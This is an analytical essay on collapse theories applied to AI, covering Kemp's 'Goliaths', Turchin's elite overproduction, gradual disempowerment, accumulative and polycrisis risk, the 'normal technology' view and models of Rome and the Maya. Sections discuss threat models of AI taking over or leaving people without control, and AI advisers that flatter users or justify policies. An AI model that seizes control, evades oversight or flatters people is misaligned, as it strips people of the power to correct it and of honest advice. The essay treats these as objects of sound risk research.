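In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp calls societies built on violent hierarchies "Goliaths", because they are large and intimidating but surprisingly easy to bring down. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that Goliaths arise where resources are easy to see, steal and store, a small group can monopolise weapons, and the land is hard to leave. Grain is the classic example of such a resource. People in Papua New Guinea took up farming about as early as the Egyptians, but their bananas, yams and taro soon spoiled, and they never formed a state.

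Once a hierarchy exists, the rich can use their wealth to gain office, soldiers and influence over what people hear, which bring in more wealth. The elite then take more and more from their subjects, their neighbours and the land. Rome's early conquests paid for free grain and the abolition of taxes in the capital, while later ones needed a bigger army and longer supply lines. Kemp calls this diminishing returns on extraction. It resembles Tainter's declining returns on complexity, except that Kemp blames the elite's pursuit of status more than the need to solve problems.

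Meanwhile corruption spreads and the public loses trust in its institutions. The few people who make the decisions are the best protected from the coming trouble and have the most to lose from reform, so they do little. Then a war, drought or epidemic causes the society to collapse.

*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes one of Kemp's main cases, Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey. The town was strikingly equal for about 1,000 years. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, then doubled in three centuries, and a few centuries later the inhabitants had left. This sequence fits Kemp's theory, but it is weak evidence that inequality caused the town's abandonment, because inequality tends to rise over time in most hierarchical societies, including those that have not yet collapsed.

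Many very unequal societies also lasted for centuries. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), a review of Kemp's book, points out that the Byzantine Empire survived for over 1,000 years. Kemp himself cites an estimate that Rome, by its end, had reached three quarters of the maximum inequality theoretically possible, but he also cites a study of 48 past societies that found about the same figure on average. If most societies were as unequal as Rome, the level of inequality can't explain why Rome fell when it did.

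Kemp can reply that inequality only makes a society vulnerable, and that collapse still requires a shock. He also says that later empires had better means of controlling their subjects than the first cities did. His evidence on how societies respond to shocks is stronger. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine found that more inclusive societies got through ancient climate shifts with less disruption, and a large study of modern natural disasters found that democratic states with capable governments were more resilient. Both findings support Kemp's claim that narrow elites handle disasters badly, which is the part of his theory that matters most for whether a shock leads to collapse.

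### Automation and the ownership of AI

Suppose AI raised output per person by 50 per cent and wages by only 20 per cent. The relative wage would then fall by 20 per cent, as in the example above, although every worker would be better paid. Whether this would cause unrest depends on whether people compare their pay with what they earned before or with what others get. Turchin's theory assumes they compare it with what others get. American politics has been turbulent at a time of great prosperity, which Mounk finds puzzling, so higher pay may not be enough to prevent unrest.

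The next link, from low wages to more elites, is less certain. In Turchin's model, low relative wages create new elites because many people can get rich by employing cheap labour. If a few companies owned most of the AI, the gains might go to a small number of existing owners instead. The number of elites would then stay flat while their average income rose, and the index would stay near 1.04, as in the second row of the table. Kemp would regard the same situation as very dangerous, because so much wealth would buy its owners political power. The two theories are often grouped together, but they disagree about how dangerous this situation would be, and it might be the most likely result of automation.

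### Graduates without careers

Turchin himself worries about AI's effect on people who expected to join the elite. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay from soon after ChatGPT appeared, he observes that earlier automation mostly hurt men without degrees, who had no leaders to organise them. AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who are much better at organising. He is most concerned about lawyers, whose profession produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. By 2020, about a quarter of reported starting salaries for law graduates were near $190,000 and about half were near $60,000, with almost none in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

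He expects AI to deliver a destabilising shock lasting perhaps a decade, and says that societies with many frustrated graduates have usually had a revolution, a civil war or both. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the later finding by Hoyer and colleagues that there is no typical crisis. The stress index doesn't help much either, because although a cut in government jobs would raise it (halving *s* doubles the EMP), it has no term for jobs in law firms or banks.

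Several commentators have taken up the idea. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites China, where unemployment among educated urban young people has exceeded 20 per cent since 2020. That problem began before ChatGPT and has not produced a revolution. Chronicles' *Elite Overproduction and Higher Education* attributes graduates' anger at commencement speakers to the same cause, but this evidence is suggestive at best.

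Employment figures give the theory little support so far. Mounk reports that about 5 per cent of recent American graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed in about 2024, and that graduates were no more likely than three decades earlier to be in jobs that didn't need a degree. Those figures predate much of the spread of AI. The 2026 survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues suggests that mass displacement had not happened by then, but firms can keep their total headcount steady while hiring fewer graduates, so new graduates could already be finding it harder to get jobs.

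Mounk also argues that people who fail to become professors or novelists can nearly always find other decent work, for instance in advertising or university administration. This is a good answer to Turchin's account of the past few decades, but it would be a poor one if AI could do those jobs too. Mounk adds that Donald Trump's new supporters were mostly working-class voters, not thwarted academics. Turchin's theory allows for this, since he holds that change takes both a mass movement and dissident elites. But he accepts that one source of pressure has eased, because the number of Americans in their twenties peaked in the late 2010s.

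### Surveillance and arms races

Kemp thinks AI is recreating the conditions in which the first Goliaths arose. Kilian quotes his claim that data is "a crucial new lootable resource", which companies collect to train AI and intelligence agencies use for mass surveillance. According to Wismayer, Kemp also argues that surveillance and national borders leave people with fewer ways to escape than ever, and that a few people can monopolise autonomous drones and nuclear warheads. Kemp calls one possible result the "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy.

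The comparison between data and grain is loose, because copying a person's data doesn't deprive them of it the way stealing a farmer's grain does. Advanced chips and data centres fit Kemp's description better, because they are scarce, visible and possible to seize.

Arms races make this harder to avoid. Kemp argues that when one aggressive state arose, its neighbours often turned to strongmen of their own for protection. A government that feared a rival's AI weapons might likewise hesitate to limit its own, even if it would prefer that no one had them.

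AI might nevertheless make very unequal societies last longer. In Kemp's account, many of the first cities broke up partly because their rulers couldn't stop people from rebelling or leaving, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could help rulers prevent both. But he argues that elites who control information make worse decisions about approaching disasters. Such a regime might put down every revolt for decades and then badly mishandle a drought or an epidemic.

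## The view that AI removes society's need for people

The rulers in Kemp's history depended on other people for grain, labour and military service, so they had to worry about rebels and runaways. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if institutions no longer needed people for these things, people could permanently lose control of their society, even if no machine tried to seize control and no ruler set out to oppress them.

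### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. Part of the reason is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that all these systems need human labour and thought to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. An employer has to offer wages that people will accept. A government needs taxpayers, and soldiers who will follow orders. A song or a belief spreads only if people care to repeat it.

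AI that did people's work better or more cheaply would remove society's need for them. It would also weaken people's deliberate control over society, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with AI. Competition discourages firms and states from holding back on AI. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will have higher costs than its rivals, and a state that insists on human commanders may have a slower army. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets and governments already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

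### The economic and cultural loops

Workers displaced by earlier machines could usually move to other jobs, but AI might compete for the new jobs too. As AI improves, companies have more reason to invest in it and less to train people, which widens the gap between what AI and people can do. People then earn a smaller share of all income, so producers have less reason to make what people want. Managers also hand decisions about hiring, purchasing and investment to AI because it makes them faster. This argument by Kulveit and colleagues builds on Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's earlier "production web" scenario, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until nobody can control them.

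Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose total output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the share people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People now have 200, twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because most of the economy no longer responds to them. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if automated firms bid up the price of land and energy so far that people can no longer afford food and housing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out a similar route in a flowchart, from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs. Welfare payments could prevent the last step, and according to the paper, much of the remedy is likely to come at that late stage.

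The cultural loop starts from the idea that customs and beliefs evolve. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, so a culture could last only if it kept its members alive and productive. That limit would no longer apply if AI produced most stories, news and conversation and the economy ran without human workers. Ideas that favour handing more over to AI could then spread even if they harmed people, and the people who accepted them would hand over more.

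### How one loss could protect another

A government could in principle make up for lost wages by taxing automated companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on one system, such as government, to correct another, such as the economy, because economic power shapes both policy and opinion. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for favourable rules, then use the extra profits to pay for more lobbying. They can also fund the media through which people learn about automation, and voters who come to see automation as natural are less likely to support limits on it. The state might also have less reason to resist the companies' influence once it no longer depended on its citizens' taxes.

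These links are plausible, and lobbying and media ownership already work this way, but nobody has measured how strong they would be. The next table uses invented strengths to show why strength matters. In each case, people first lose 10 per cent of their influence over the economy. A link strength of 0.4 means that each loss in one system causes a loss 0.4 times as large in every other system.

| Strength of each link | Final loss in the economy if only economy and state are linked | Final loss in the economy if culture is linked to both |
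|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| 0.45 | 12.5% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | no limit until nothing is left to lose |

Links of 0.5 raise the loss by only a third when there are two systems, but with three they are strong enough for the loop to sustain itself. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' decision to study the economy, culture and the state together. But the links could also spread a recovery, for instance if voters forced a government to restrain companies and the companies then had less money for lobbying.

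### Accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence, while the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with society breaking down. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk decisive if an abrupt event would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that pursues a badly chosen goal and overpowers everyone who tries to stop it. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some further event causes an "unrecoverable collapse".

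She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and politics and corporate resistance have prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

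Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could cause a catastrophe once a society is fragile. But the perturbation in her story, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, is enormous and might cause one in a healthy society too. The story would better support her hypothesis if the trigger were something people had survived before, such as a recession or a regional blackout.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most of those economies recovered within a few years, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

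The other objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track or predict. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it is realistic and gives regulators a reason to watch how harms combine. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need thresholds for what counts as dangerous, which she leaves to later research, so her hypothesis is hard to test for now.

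### The polycrisis threat model

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a closely related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions.

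Most of the weight falls on the second claim. Bales supports it by describing four ways in which AI could reduce a society's capacity to deal with problems in general:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to the kind of elite conflict that Turchin describes, and so to weaker government.
- Responding to repeated cyberattacks or other harms could use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
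- The rich could fail to act, as in Kemp's account of protected elites.
- Disinformation could make it hard to agree on what the problems are.

Any of these would make every other harm worse. Bales also describes a loop in which disinformation damages the economy, the resulting unemployment alienates people, and alienated people believe more disinformation. He notes that such a loop is most worrying when its effect shrinks slowly or not at all with each round, which means a loop gain near 1 or above, but he doesn't estimate the gain.

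Bales deliberately considers only how things could go wrong, which suits his aim of showing that the danger deserves study. He sets aside, for example, the possibility that AI helps cyber defenders more than attackers, or that an early accident leads to better regulation. His argument therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a polycrisis is.

### Whether this is a theory of collapse

Relative disempowerment need not involve collapse in Tainter's sense. The same is true of the three routes to catastrophe that Bales describes: a few people or states gain extreme power, AI systems come to make the main decisions, or AI seizes control outright. He mentions only in a footnote the route closest to an ordinary collapse, in which a weakened society is more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war.

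Absolute disempowerment is harder to classify. Schools, hospitals and courts might close while automated companies became more numerous and specialised. Whether this would be a collapse by Tainter's definition depends on whether roles and institutions run by machines count towards a society's complexity, though the classification would matter little to the people living there.

Competition could make a breakdown less likely, because if it penalises firms and states that rely too much on people, it should also penalise those whose systems keep failing. But competition rewards performance in ordinary years, when spare staff and reserve stocks look like waste. A company that cuts both may do better than its rivals until a shock arrives, and if all the companies make the same cuts, none of them will have reserves when it does.

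Disempowerment would lead to collapse only if the automated institutions also became fragile, a shock exceeded what they could absorb, and people were then unable to take over the work or repair the damage. One reason to expect fragility is that employees, customers and voters find faults and complain, and institutions that no longer need them may stop listening. This would fit Kemp's finding that narrow elites handle disasters badly. But AI might find faults better than people do, so the link from disempowerment to fragility needs its own evidence.

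### Human owners and aligned AI

Several critics accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, argues this in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from newly built ones would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers this more likely than complete disempowerment, and thinks the same of a takeover by plainly misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want.

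Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people without wages would rely on it more heavily. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. Kulveit also thinks ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that British kings lost their power by force, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II was overthrown. The example therefore fits a violent takeover better than a gradual drift.

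Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves. In Davidson's view, they should be able to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly and could ask truthful AI advisers where the competition was heading. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations, whose nominal leaders often serve the institution more than it serves them. An AI loyal to the state could leave the state's leaders approving decisions they had no real part in, while one loyal to a president could make that president a dictator.

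This dispute matters less to the question of collapse than it appears, because if Davidson is right, the result is the concentration of wealth and power that Kemp considers so dangerous.

Another proposal is to give everyone an AI that represents their interests. A LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* identifies disagreement about whether everyone would get such an AI, even if it cost nothing extra to build, and whether having one would be enough. Davidson is optimistic about both, but he also presents a counterargument that he finds more convincing than he expected. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, companies might stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and politicians might choose AI advisers that justify their policies. He still guesses, without using a model, that if developers solved alignment, complete disempowerment would be about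 a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

He adds that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover only if people act before the companies and officials who benefit become too strong to oppose.

### Resistance, and the reception in 2026

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only reinforcing feedbacks and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who won limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently under American, European and Chinese institutions,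 which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

The criticism is mostly fair but slightly overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks at what point balancing feedbacks would fail to contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect automated security forces to suppress it. The Luddites' example shows that people are likely to resist, but because the Luddites lost, it gives little reason to expect resistance to succeed.

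Resistance could cause a breakdown. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. It would work like a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A violent conflict between people who depended on the AI industry and people it had displaced could destroy institutions that the technology alone would have left intact. Neither of the original papers develops this route, which leads to collapse more directly than the quiet loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

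By then the idea had spread well beyond specialist forums. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had published a version of the argument as *Position* (2025). In October 2026 it reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which a researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The next day, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed it alongside an MIT study of more than 20 companies, in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. EconoTimes rightly described the wider loss of influence as a possible future that nobody had measured. The MIT finding is consistent with the early stage of the theory, but equally consistent with a future in which people remain supervisors and keep their bargaining power.

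Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, considers the slow route more worrying than a takeover. He argues that AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people for now from a sudden loss of control. But he expects companies to close the gap largely by rebuilding human work around what AI can do, much as Waymo first ran its driverless taxis only in sunny suburbs with new, regular roads.

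## The view that societies adjust before they collapse

The fourth view starts from the fact that people respond to trouble. They look for substitutes when something runs short, repair or abandon machines that fail, and demand laws against products that hurt them. Each response is a balancing feedback. People who hold this view can accept that the reinforcing loops in the other three views are real, but they think the balancing ones usually act sooner and more strongly.

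### Scarcity and invention

Boserup made the classic argument for this view in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). She argued, against Malthus, that a growing population leads farmers to adopt more intensive methods. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two, and leave it for 20 years or more while the trees grow back. Ash from the burnt trees fertilises the soil and few weeds have survived the shade, so the farmers do little except plant and harvest. As their numbers grow, they return to each patch sooner, until they are cropping the same fields every year. They then also have to plough, weed, manure and perhaps irrigate.

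Boserup's key claim is that farmers often know intensive methods long before they use them. They avoid these methods because each tonne of grain takes more work, and adopt them when they run out of spare land. Suppose a village has 200 hectares, crops a twentieth of it each year and harvests one tonne per hectare. If it crops all the land every year at the same yield, the harvest rises from 10 tonnes to 200, enough to feed 20 times as many people. But if each tonne takes 50 days of work instead of 20, each person must work two and a half times as long. These figures are invented, but Roman notes that researchers who later compiled real figures also found falling returns to farm labour.

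In a market economy, prices produce much the same response. A scarce material becomes more expensive, so buyers use less of it and inventors can earn more by finding a substitute. This explains how a society under pressure can keep going, but it doesn't guarantee that a substitute exists or that anyone will find it in time. The price response also works best for things that people buy and sell. A shortage of skilled workers raises their pay, which attracts trainees. Public trust has no price, so a shortage of it doesn't prompt the same response.

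### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that societies will adjust to AI is about the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

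"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people start using the products, and finally organisations restructure around what the products can do. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and the last is the slowest. For example, factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

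The delay matters because AI does harm mainly when people use it, so slow adoption gives them many chances to notice a mistake. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures help to explain why organisations making important decisions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical models. The example supports them, but it also shows that a fault may not be corrected until after patients have been exposed to it.

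Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the claim that competition forces firms to hand over control. They argue that unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and has done best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Where firms could profit from carelessness, as steamboat and mine operators did in the nineteenth century, regulation made them pay for the harm and ended the race to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has not followed this pattern. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect society.

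Most of the slow harms discussed in the previous section, such as inequality and the loss of social trust, are more like the harms of social media than like car crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor take these harms very seriously and mention Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk by name. They say that such harms are unlikely to be existential, which is the point that matters most here, but they don't explain why. They describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending one.

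### Capability and adoption by late 2026

Rapid progress in AI models does not by itself refute this view, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human researchers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an early test of whether AI can do research on its own, in which AI agents wrote papers on open-ended problems and expert reviewers rejected them. That result applies to the models of mid-2026 and could be out of date within months.

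Reliability is a better test, because it affects whether an organisation can safely leave AI to work alone. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, a company can give it only those. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task is much less useful. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of model releases, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He says the final stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves, has hardly begun even in software engineering.

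Surveys of employers are consistent with this view. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of Census Bureau surveys of American businesses. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 per cent said that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months. Two years later the figure was 95.7 per cent, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

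The evidence that adoption itself is slow is weaker. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same Census survey, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, nearly every business would be using AI within about ten years. The share in health care and social assistance rose more, from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They can reply that these figures count any use at all, including a doctor's use of AI to type up dictated notes. They also cite surveys of American doctors in which the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. Both points are reasonable, but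 the data on second opinions are old.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who use AI to attack, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their own systems, because they think trying to keep powerful AI out of attackers' hands will delay attackers by a few months at most.

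### How fast governments respond to visible harm

Governments can act quickly when a harm is obvious. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. About five weeks later, US regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too much in a short time.

A more recent case began in late December 2025, when large numbers of users started using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok about two weeks later, on 10 January 2026. In early February, about six weeks after the images began to spread, Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. But Parliament had passed that law the previous June, so most of the work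 on it was done before the images appeared.

The Grok images were also public, and people knew which product had made them. Other harms may stay hidden unless companies have to disclose them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several security incidents from 2026, including a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose. A gradual loss of skill or influence would be even harder to report because it involves no distinct incident.

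### What survives a collapse

Some archaeologists and historians think that even the famous collapses were mostly adjustments. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), an essay collection edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, was largely a reply to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. McAnany and Yoffee argue that societies have rarely collapsed completely. Political systems failed and people left cities, but those people reorganised and had descendants, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Guy Middleton likewise argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that a collapse usually ends a state or a political system, not a people or its culture. In *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), John Haldon and colleagues add that the word often dramatises the past and hides the choices people made, and that whether a change looks like a collapse depends partly on who is looking.

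Much of this is compatible with Tainter, who defines collapse as a political event. It corrects the idea that a collapse wipes everything out and gives some reason to expect recovery, but it is much weaker evidence that societies adjust in time to prevent a collapse. A language can also survive the deaths of most of its speakers, and some skills do disappear, as writing did in Greece after the palaces fell.

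### Why a late correction can overshoot

Balancing feedbacks must be fast enough as well as strong enough to prevent a collapse. Suppose a pasture can support 1,000 sheep and the villagers have 600. Each year they change the flock by half the difference between 1,000 and their latest count. If the count is up to date, they add 200 sheep in the first year and 100 in the next, and the flock approaches 1,000 without exceeding it. If the count is old, they keep adding sheep after the pasture is full.

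| Year | Up-to-date count | Count two years old | Count three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 975 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 994 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 998 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 775 | 700 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 925 | 400 |

The villagers follow the same rule in all three cases, and only the delay differs. With a two-year delay, the flock overshoots, falls too far and eventually settles at 1,000. With a three-year delay, the villagers' corrections make the flock unstable, and each swing is larger than the last. The table also assumes that the grass always recovers, which is optimistic. If 1,500 sheep stripped the pasture to bare soil, it might afterwards support only 500, and reducing the flock to 1,000 would no longer be enough.

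How long a society can safely wait before responding to a harm depends on how fast the damage grows. If the damage doubles every year, it is about 8 per cent larger after six weeks but 32 times as large after five years. Taking five years to pass a law might therefore be acceptable for a technology that spreads over 40 years, but disastrous if it spreads in five. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators might intervene too late if adoption were very rapid, although in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in important tasks.

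### Whether the responding institutions stay intact

Balancing feedbacks also depend on courts, regulators, newspapers and competent officials, all of which AI could weaken. In the earlier example of a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9, a balancing loop of −0.25 kept the total loss to less than three times the initial one. If the balancing loop were half as strong, the total would be 4.4 times the initial loss. Someone who watched only the original harm would miss this change, because the reinforcing loop would be no stronger than before.

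Narayanan and Kapoor have stressed this condition more as their argument has developed. In May 2026 they wrote that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures had "hobbled" the American government's ability to provide them. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were calling institutions an important source of stability that also needed serious reform. The same institutional slowness that keeps a hospital from rushing to adopt a bad tool also keeps a legislature from responding to the harm.

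Some safeguards work partly because people have kept AI out of them. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that strict safeguards in nuclear command systems mean AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons. RAND's researchers said this could change if governments made AI part of the chain of decisions.

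## What past collapses show, and where the comparison fails

Supporters of all four views appeal to past collapses. For some of these, researchers have modeled the supposed feedback with equations and compared the results with archaeological data. Other researchers have listed hundreds of states and looked for patterns in how long they lasted.

### Western Rome

Roman and Palmer (2019), in *The Growth and Decline of the Western Roman Empire*, link three quantities over the thousand years from 500 BC to AD 500: the size of the army *A*, the territory *T* in square kilometres, and the silver content of the coins *S*, from 0 to 1. Conquest brought in silver, which paid for more soldiers, who took more land. But the returns on conquest declined, as in Tainter's account, so a very large territory lowered the quality of the coins, and with poorer coins the army and the territory shrank. The yearly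 changes are:

change in *A* = 1,142 × (*S*/0.5 − 1)

change in *T* = 326 × (*A*/200,000 − 1) + 14,276 × (*S*/0.5 − 1)

change in *S* = 0.002856 × (1 − *T*/2,500,000)

In the model, an empire with exactly 200,000 soldiers, 2.5 million square kilometres of territory and coins that are half silver stays unchanged. From any other starting point, the three quantities rise and fall around those values in a cycle that lasts 1,100 years. The next table shows the cycle that best matches Rome.

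| Year | Soldiers | Territory (million km²) | Silver in the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BC | 200,000 | 2.4 | 100% |
| AD 175 | 400,000 | 5.0 | 50% |
| AD 300 | 351,000 | 4.4 | 17% |
| AD 395, just before the empire divided | 262,000 | 3.3 | 2% |

The coins have lost half their silver by the time the empire reaches its largest size. This is a balancing feedback that acts too late, as when the villagers set the size of their flock from an old count. A society can therefore decline steeply even if no reinforcing loop has a gain above 1.

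In the model, Rome could have avoided the decline by halving its army and territory in AD 171, under Marcus Aurelius, and keeping its coins half silver. Roman and Palmer present this as a thought experiment and doubt that the real empire could have done it.

The curves' close fit to the historical data is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roman and Palmer noticed that the data looked like sine and cosine curves and derived their equations from those curves. A good fit was therefore almost guaranteed. They also imposed the empire's division in 395 from outside the model and left out gold coins. They accept that many other models could fit equally well.

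Historians also dispute whether the strain came from inside the empire. History & Policy (2006) blames the collapse of the silver coinage in the third century on Persia, where a new dynasty built a rival superpower from the 230s and defeated three Roman emperors. Rome then needed a far larger army than its silver could pay for. This explains the worst of the debasement but not its beginning, since Nero reduced the coins' silver content as early as AD 64. For the final stage, *The Roman Dominate from the Perspective of Demographic-Structural Theory* (Baker, 2011) finds that the West was declining from about 350, long before the Germanic invasions of the fifth century. An internal loop may well have weakened Rome, but a model that omits rival powers can't show how much.

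### The Classic Maya

Between about 750 and 1050, the Maya lowlands lost their network of states and the monuments and inscriptions that went with it. Demarest notes that the loss was rapid in some regions and gradual in others. Tikal, in present-day Guatemala, built its tallest temple in 747 and lost most of its population between 830 and 950, according to Resilience's *Achieving Sustainable Societies*.

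*The dynamics of human-environment interactions in the collapse of the Classic Maya* (Roman, Palmer and Brede, 2017) models 1,000 square kilometres of farmland. Some people rotate forest plots as Boserup described, others farm intensively, and the rest build monuments when there is food to spare. An intensive farmer produces 20 times as much but exhausts the land 20 times as fast. From AD 550, 73 per cent of each new generation takes up intensive farming. The population grows to about 100 people per square kilometre, the land wears out, and the population falls steeply around 900. If nobody changes how they farm, the population rises only modestly and never crashes.

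In the model, the population settles at a steady level if intensive farmers each harvest less than a critical amount, but goes through a large boom and bust if they each harvest more.

Roman and colleagues found that their curves differed from the archaeological estimates by about 10 per cent of the total for population and 15 per cent for monument building. But they chose the year 550 and the figure of 73 per cent because those values gave the best fit, and the model doesn't explain why farmers changed their methods. As support, they cite an estimate that at least 70 per cent of the Maya worked in farming, but that estimate covers all farmers, so it is weak evidence of how many farmed intensively.

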